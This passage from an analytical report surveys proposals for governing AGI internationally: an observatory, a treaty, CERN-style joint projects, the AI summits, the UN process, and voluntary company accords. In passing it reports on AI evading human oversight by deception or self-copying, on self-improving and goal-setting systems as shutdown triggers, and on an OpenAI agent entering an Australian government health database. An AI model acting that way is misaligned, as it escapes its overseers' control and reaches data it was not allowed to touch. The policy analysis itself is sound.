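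Bengio was right about AGI, though. It is not one of the report's seven subject areas, and the panel mentions it only in a list of things people have meant by "AI". The panel's examples of future briefs include the environment, child safety and financial markets, and its list of gaps in the evidence includes labour markets and supply chains, but loss of control is in neither. The panel has therefore acknowledged the risk without announcing further work on it. Other scientists do treat it as a research topic, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate section on how to assess it.

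In public, Bengio goes further than his panel. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports his warning that, as AI improves, scientists cannot rule out a catastrophe caused by people misusing the systems or by the systems themselves. At the briefing he described how AI might design ever better versions of itself, and said some people at AI companies think this could be as close as 18 months to two years away. He said he was agnostic about that.

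Industry ties have also become a problem for the panel's reputation. A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not settled what its independence meant or how it would demonstrate it. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Excluding everyone with such ties would exclude much of the expertise on advanced AI, which is inside the companies. An Oxford submission, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), had suggested a compromise of at most three experts with industry ties in each working group. Glenn's own panel would not meet a strict rule against such ties either, since Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic.

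### How an observatory would work

Glenn's Global AGI Observatory would follow AGI research as it happens and warn governments early, whereas the two existing panels mostly summarize published research. In its Delphi report, The Millennium Project wanted the UN to monitor "leading indicators" that superintelligence might be emerging and to suggest what governments should do.

Glenn has not said what the indicators would be. His slides do include four conditions that, according to the head of Microsoft AI, should together trigger a shutdown: the system can improve itself by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without human involvement. These would make reasonable indicators, because an observatory could track each one and warn people before a system met all four. *International AI Institutions* describes a more detailed proposal for a Global AI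 Observatory, which Geoff Mulgan and others made in 2023. The observatory would keep a register of the most important AI systems and a database of incidents in a standard format, and publish an annual report.

The main difficulty is access, because self-improving AI would probably appear first inside a company. Bengio pointed out at the briefing that companies already use internal models that nobody else has. Climate scientists can take their own measurements, but an observatory without access to the companies would hear about a breakthrough when everyone else did. One precedent for mandatory reporting is the convention that countries adopted in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, which requires them to notify other countries that a nuclear accident could affect. A similar duty to report dangerous AI results would also need a treaty, so Glenn's Observatory partly depends on his framework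 convention. If governments gave it the same mandate as the UN panel, it would also miss military AGI projects.

### Facts first or a treaty first

At the launch of the UN panel's report, an AFP journalist echoed Glenn's old complaint about the IPCC model, saying the IPCC had spent years explaining the science and "it didn't work". Bengio replied that the UN had created a separate forum for governments to discuss policy, and that scientists could still campaign outside the panel.

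The IPCC's record is better than this suggests. It published its first assessment in 1990, and countries adopted the UN's climate convention two years later. The trouble came afterwards, when governments had to accept costly cuts in emissions that better science could not make cheap. Assessment has worked much better for the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, scientists report regularly to the member countries, which can tighten existing limits without ratifying a new treaty each time. These countries have phased out nearly all the chemicals the protocol covers. It helped that only a few companies made the chemicals and that they could sell substitutes. AI also has few leading developers, but they have no obvious substitute for AGI to sell.

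The ozone case supports Glenn's wish for both a convention and an observatory, because governments had a treaty through which to act on the scientists' findings. There is still good reason to start with the facts, since governments that disagree about what AI can do are unlikely to agree on red lines and might write the wrong thresholds into a treaty. Ressa argued that the panel's report is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it does not tell anyone what to do. Huw Roberts, one of the critics in *International AI Institutions*, points out that almost two decades of international assessments came before the IPCC, and that scientists agree much less about some AI risks.

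However, Glenn does not think there are two decades to spare. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concedes that governments which wait for conclusive evidence may miss their chance to act. Ressa also called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to agree on it. A panel that works by consensus will therefore tend to be slowest to address contested dangers such as loss of control, which worries Glenn most. He does not oppose the panel, and his May list of next steps included an AGI working group for it. The working group would be quicker to set up than an observatory, but it would have no better access to the companies' research than the panel has now.

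### Three things called "CERN for AI"

The UN panel suggested that developing AI now takes so much effort that countries may have to pool their money, chips, data and talent. CERN is the usual model. Twelve European states founded it in 1954 to build particle accelerators that most of them could not afford alone. Members pay according to their national income, share the machines and have one vote each on the council. CERN's convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results public.

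People use "CERN for AI" to mean at least three different plans, one of which is a European research centre. LAION, a network that promotes open AI research, called for a publicly overseen facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a European institution that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and cost more than €30 billion over its first three years. Such a centre would give Europe a say in how AI develops, but it could also add another competitor to the race that Glenn wants to slow.

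Europe is building something more like a set of shared computers. The EU's "AI factories" give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers. The EU also plans much larger "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, which governments and companies would pay for together. It has also started a small pilot called RAISE, a virtual institute that pools resources for scientists who work on or with AI. Europe has copied CERN's shared facilities, but the people who use them mostly pursue their own projects, and none of these programs is meant to govern AGI.

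Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed a joint safety laboratory, the "AI Safety Project", in 2023. It would have plenty of computing power, its own engineers and access to the companies' models. Governments, companies and civil society would all take part. *International AI Institutions* notes that the project would divide up sensitive information and restrict access to models, so it would be much less open than CERN. It could also draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them. But the laboratory would fill a gap in Glenn's scheme, since he wants developers to prove that an AGI is safe and nobody yet knows how to do that.

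The most ambitious plan is a single international project to build AGI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, but work on narrower AI could continue. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately left aside whether the moratorium was politically feasible.

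The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent for this than CERN, which has no monopoly on physics. Under the plan, the United States proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Americans would have given up their bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first. The plan failed, and within three years the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. Daniel Dewey, who suggested a similar monopoly for hazardous AI, admitted that it might be politically intractable.

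### Who would own AGI

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) compares the CERN model with a national "Manhattan Project" and with Intelsat, a satellite consortium of the 1960s in which countries held shares. Bostrom prefers to leave AGI to companies whose shares people and governments all over the world can buy, under rules set by the host government. He concedes that a project run by the UN would be more inclusive, but he doubts that those who now have power and money would agree to it. He also thinks it would be slow and would struggle to keep secrets if it hired staff from nearly 200 countries.

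Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to argue that his model is fairer than nationalisation. The coefficient runs from 0 if everyone owns the same amount to almost 1 if one person owns everything. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042). He puts the coefficient for global share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is not much of an improvement. A project in which every person on Earth had an equal stake would have a coefficient of 0.

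Control could be more unequal than ownership. Bostrom gives the example of share classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one each, the holders of that 1% would have about 91% of the votes (10 ÷ 10.99). He would like voting rights to be widely spread, but his model does not guarantee it.

### Glenn's version

Glenn does not propose a single AGI project. The closest thing in his panel's report is the framework convention's "joint research facilities" for higher-risk AGI, which the panel did not describe further. If companies could still build such systems elsewhere, the facilities would be something like Ho's safety laboratory. Otherwise, the convention would create a MAGIC for the riskiest systems.

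The Delphi study had a more specific version, which 42% of those who rated it expected to be highly effective. The Millennium Project asked about putting the most powerful chips for training and running AI into a limited number of computing centres under international supervision, with "symmetric access rights" for all parties to the treaty. Countries and companies would share the machines but could still build their own AI on them. Inspection would be easier because inspectors would know where the chips were. The question did not specify whether symmetric access meant equal time for every country, which would give Malta as much as China, or whether the supervisors could refuse a dangerous training run.

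One participant called the centres "a very juicy and possibly lucrative target for hackers" and said the UN would need the best cybersecurity on Earth. A few sites are easier to guard than the data centres of many competing companies, but a successful break-in would expose more. CERN avoids most of this problem by publishing its results, which a laboratory with dangerous models could not do.

The centres would also concentrate power, and the host country's police and soldiers would be nearest if it decided to seize them. Bostrom suggests spreading a company's data centres across several countries to make this harder, although each extra site would also need defending. He also mentions a lock that would let a certain number of key-holders disable the hardware remotely. That number is hard to choose. If any three of nine governments could switch off a joint project, three of them could threaten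 a shutdown to extract concessions, but if eight had to agree, the host and one ally could block a shutdown.

Countries that stay outside are a bigger problem for MAGIC than for an ordinary research centre, because MAGIC's monopoly fails if anyone else builds AGI. It would need the same inspections as the schemes that police AI, as well as a laboratory. By the UN panel's figures, the United States and China have 90% of the computing power in the largest clusters, so a project that included both would have few serious rivals. Access to the centres would attract countries with few chips, but the two leaders have the most to lose from sharing, since they would mostly be giving others access to their own.

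Companies would lose money as well. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle were investing about $650 billion a year in early 2026, roughly 400 times CERN's annual budget, though not all of it was for AI. Governments would have to pay the companies huge compensation or force them to hand over their chips. A Delphi participant objected that AGI development would slow without profits. Miotti, who wants to prohibit superintelligence, would see that as a benefit. Bostrom's model lets investors keep their returns, which makes the model easier to adopt but leaves investors with a reason to hurry.

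## The AI summits and the route through the United Nations

Governments would need somewhere to negotiate any of these schemes. Since 2023 they have discussed advanced AI mainly at a series of summits, each with a different host, and since 2025 they have also had a process at the United Nations. Glenn wants the General Assembly to hold a special session devoted to AGI.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

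Britain limited the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to 100 people from 30 countries, mostly ones with advanced AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit* from the Washington think tank CSIS. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States, China and India. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* quotes their warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced systems, especially in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The signatories promised little beyond further cooperation, but the United States and China had signed the same warning about catastrophe, which they did not do at any of the next three summits.

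The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most specific promises of the series. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) lists ten countries and the EU as signatories of the leaders' declaration. China attended but is not on the list. In a separate statement, ministers recognised that AI could pose severe risks if it helped terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. The UK government also announced that 16 companies, including Zhipu from China, had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, though each company would judge for itself what was sufficient.

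President Macron wanted the Paris summit in February 2025 to focus on investment and opportunity. More than 1,000 people attended from over 100 countries. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal properly with national security, while the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign such a vague text. CSIS notes that many of the companies had kept their Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks, but none of them presented one at the summit, where they showed new products instead.

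When it met in New Delhi in February 2026, the summit had become "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). It drew 300,000 people. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed the declaration at signing; others joined later. Both the United States and China signed, although one participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* found Chinese participation "almost nonexistent" because the summit clashed with Chinese New Year. The declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI but focused on spreading the technology, and everything in it was voluntary.

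Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names prosperity and the safe and trustworthy use of AI as the two priorities. The Swiss delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN until 2025. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that the president wants the summit to deal with international law and build commonly accepted rules. That would bring it closer to Glenn's agenda than the summits in Paris and New Delhi were.

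### What became of the safety institutes

The summits' most lasting result may be the national institutes that test advanced models. Britain launched the first around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States and others followed. At the Seoul summit, governments set out to link the institutes in an international network. *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*, from the Korea Economic Institute of America, describes an American plan to bring them together in San Francisco later that year.

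Britain and the United States then dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the American one later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brookings wrote in March 2026 that the American centre still convened the network. The centre also still tests models. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that it agreed in May to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, having made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024.

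These institutes are the closest existing equivalent to the national licensing bodies in Glenn's scheme, but they cannot refuse a licence. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order is voluntary and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. It also gives the lead to the Treasury and the security agencies, and it is unclear how the centre's tests will fit in.

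### The Assembly's own process

In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution creating two bodies, the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others would discuss policy. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, called for help in building its members' AI capacity and for a real part in making the rules.

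The consensus did not last. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the United States came out against all multilateral governance of AI on the eve of the Dialogue's ceremonial launch that September. In February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members.

The first full session of the Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs counted nearly 4,000 people who registered an interest or came, and La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that more than 170 countries were represented. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and growth. In the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening, Guterres asked for common baselines and testing methods for the most advanced systems. He also proposed a child safety pledge and a fund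 to give poorer countries data, skills and computing power.

AGI was not one of the four themes of the Dialogue, which covers only civilian AI. Participants had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is awkward for Glenn, because governments would have to vote for his special session. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but Tanner and colleagues point out that it has no mandate to meet after that.

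### Glenn's campaign for a special session

Glenn has pursued the session mainly through letters and personal contacts. In September 2024 he and two organisations sent an open letter with 230 signatures to Philémon Yang, the incoming President of the General Assembly. Mindplex reports that they also wanted a "committee of the willing" to draft a UN convention, with one section on ANI and another on AGI.

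A year later he went to New York to discuss his panel's recommendations with the Council of Presidents. In *Mini Trip Report*, Glenn (2025) recounts a dinner at which the Council and Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's new president, talked about AGI. He wrote that he was arranging to brief member states. The Council adopted a declaration that mentioned AGI, and The Millennium Project hoped that an informal group of countries would take up the cause.

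The next letter came on 16 March 2026. It had more than thirty signatories and was addressed to Baerbock, Guterres and the co-chairs of the scientific panel. In the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026), Glenn said the world could not wait a year for the panel's first findings. The panel published them three and a half months after the letter. But he was right that findings would not be enough, since governments have not agreed to any new limits in response.

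None of the people who received the March letter can call a special session alone. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General convenes one at the request of the Security Council or a majority of member states. The Assembly's rules also let a single state start the process by requesting a session. The Secretary-General then consults the other states, and the session goes ahead if a majority, currently 97 of 193, agree within 30 days. No country can veto a session requested this way, so Glenn could get one without American consent if one government asked and 96 others agreed.

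As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have made that request. In his May slides for the Council of Presidents, Glenn still listed it under "For Discussion", next to "More Club of Rome letters?" The list also included a draft UN treaty that José Villalobos, a member of his panel, was leading at the Future of Life Institute, and a resolution for the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, to set up a committee to write model laws for licensing AGI. The model laws look like the more practical idea, because a country could adopt one without waiting for the UN.

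The subject has reached the UN without a special session. In September 2026, speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate, compared with five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The scientific panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack and the risk of losing human control, a subject missing from its July list of future briefs. This attention is partly good news for Glenn, but it also weakens his case that only a special session would get governments to pay attention.

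A session might not achieve much anyway. The Assembly held one on COVID-19 in December 2020, months after the pandemic began, and it consisted mostly of speeches. A convention would take much longer to negotiate and would bind only the countries that ratified it.

### Washington's objection

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that countries have different needs and should therefore govern AI locally (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He said that centralised control would slow adoption and could help tyrants, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts out developing countries. He cited nuclear power as a technology that people had abandoned out of fear. At the General Assembly in September 2026, Trump rejected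 any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*).

Kratsios has a point about developing countries, whose governments want access to AI more urgently than protection from it. But local rules cannot deal with a system that crosses borders. On the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Even the strictest regulation of Australian companies would not have prevented that. As for established companies, a licensing rule that applies only above a high level of compute would mainly affect the largest developers and exempt most of their smaller rivals.

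The United States also cooperates more than its speeches suggest. It signed the New Delhi declaration and leads Pax Silica, a 24-signatory group that aims to secure the supply of chips and minerals. Trump told the Assembly in 2025 that AI could help verify the Biological Weapons Convention and that the UN could play a constructive part in particular projects, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The administration will join arrangements that it can shape and leave, but Glenn's convention would not be easy to shape or, if it worked, to leave.

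### Beijing's offer

China speaks much more favourably of the UN. In a 2024 plan with African countries, it endorsed international governance frameworks with the UN as the main channel, according to Lingua Sinica. It is also setting up its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a way to help other countries develop AI rather than as an exclusive club.

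Experts at a Brookings discussion that month were unimpressed. The organisation had no Western signatories and few African ones, and some of the experts thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. China has already helped poorer countries by releasing models that anyone can download, but this has little to do with controlling AGI, and releasing powerful models makes some kinds of control harder.

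China also gives up very little by supporting the UN as long as the United States blocks binding rules. Nobody will know how far that support extends until someone proposes a treaty allowing foreign inspectors to visit Chinese data centres.

### Is the UN too slow?

Even UN officials doubt that the UN could produce such a treaty soon. Baerbock said in July 2026 that agreement among 193 countries was "almost impossible", and that the world could not create the UN again today. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also quotes Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, who considered binding global frameworks essentially out of reach in the current climate.

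The UN has moved fairly quickly by its own standards. Its advisory body recommended a panel and a dialogue in September 2024, the Assembly created both within a year, and the panel reported in July 2026, 22 months after the recommendation. But the panel estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, that length grew about 9-fold to 45-fold in those 22 months (2^(22 ÷ 7) ≈ 9 and 2^(22 ÷ 4) ≈ 45).

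Technical standards may be a quicker route, because countries can adopt them without ratifying a treaty. Officials at the telecommunications agency, which already has a standard for comparing AI models, see them as the most practical place to start. However, whoever writes the tests strongly influences what counts as safe, and Stokel-Walker found that Chinese institutions were leading much of that work while Western executives paid little attention.

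The complaint that the UN is politicised also applies to the summits, since the United States did not sign the Paris declaration, partly because of disagreements over diversity and the environment. A smaller meeting can avoid some of these disputes by leaving out the countries that would raise them. Whether this helps depends on whether those countries' cooperation is needed later.

### Everyone or a few

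The Millennium Project argues that AGI governance will fail if only "a small circle of experts and powerful states" design it. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* cites a 2024 finding that 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives, while seven, all developed, belonged to every one. Baerbock (2025) likewise called AI "too important to be left to just a privileged few" in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*.

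The case for a small group is that the United States and China have most of the computing power. They could enforce much of any limit they agreed on, and without their agreement the signatures of the other 191 UN members would not stop the race. The Seoul summit partly supports this argument, since it had the shortest list of national leaders and obtained the strongest promises from companies. But the host's priorities also mattered, and any forum could have approached those companies. In NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, Renan Araujo, who sat on Glenn's panel, said that nobody wants burdensome bureaucracy and that the United States had succeeded in starting small coalitions. He also expected the problems to become more international.

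Glenn's claim is too strong as a general rule. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and presented identical drafts in 1967, and nearly every country has since joined. But the other countries bargained over the drafts and obtained help with nuclear power and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. A treaty on AGI would probably need a similar bargain, perhaps including something like the fund Guterres proposed.

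Countries outside the small group have reason to want such promises in writing. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica sought reassurance about access to American models after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Governments that fear being cut off may turn to Chinese models or build their own, and either would make an agreement among a few countries harder to maintain.

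The same experts doubted that the September Assembly would achieve much without cooperation between the United States and China on specific issues. A few days after the Security Council meeting, the two countries announced that they would set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and hold talks on AI in November, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree*. Such a channel might stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it does not limit what either side builds.

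### Deals with the companies

Companies are also making commitments outside the summits and the UN. On 29 September 2026, a week after rejecting global control of AI at the UN, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

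On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI's abilities that would go further. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is roughly how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower number is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to work on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

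| Arrangement | Members | Legal force | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glenn's framework convention | Any state that ratifies it | Binding on those states | The 2025 panel proposed no penalties |
| New Delhi declaration | 86 countries and two organisations at signing | Voluntary | None |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Voluntary | Outside auditors hired by the companies |
| OpenAI's proposal | Labs that choose to join | None yet | Not settled |

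The accord has dates and named companies, which Glenn's convention lacks, and an auditor could start work at OpenAI before diplomats have drafted any of the convention. But a company that pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, and it can also leave the accord. OpenAI's limits would be closer to the tripwires that Glenn's panel wanted, since both would require developers to stop at a certain point until they had shown that it was safe to continue. A convention could eventually make such limits law.

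It would also have to cover China. At least one Chinese company joined the Seoul commitments, but none has joined the accord. American labs might accept a limit while they are ahead, but would be unlikely to keep to it for long if a Chinese rival were about to exceed it.
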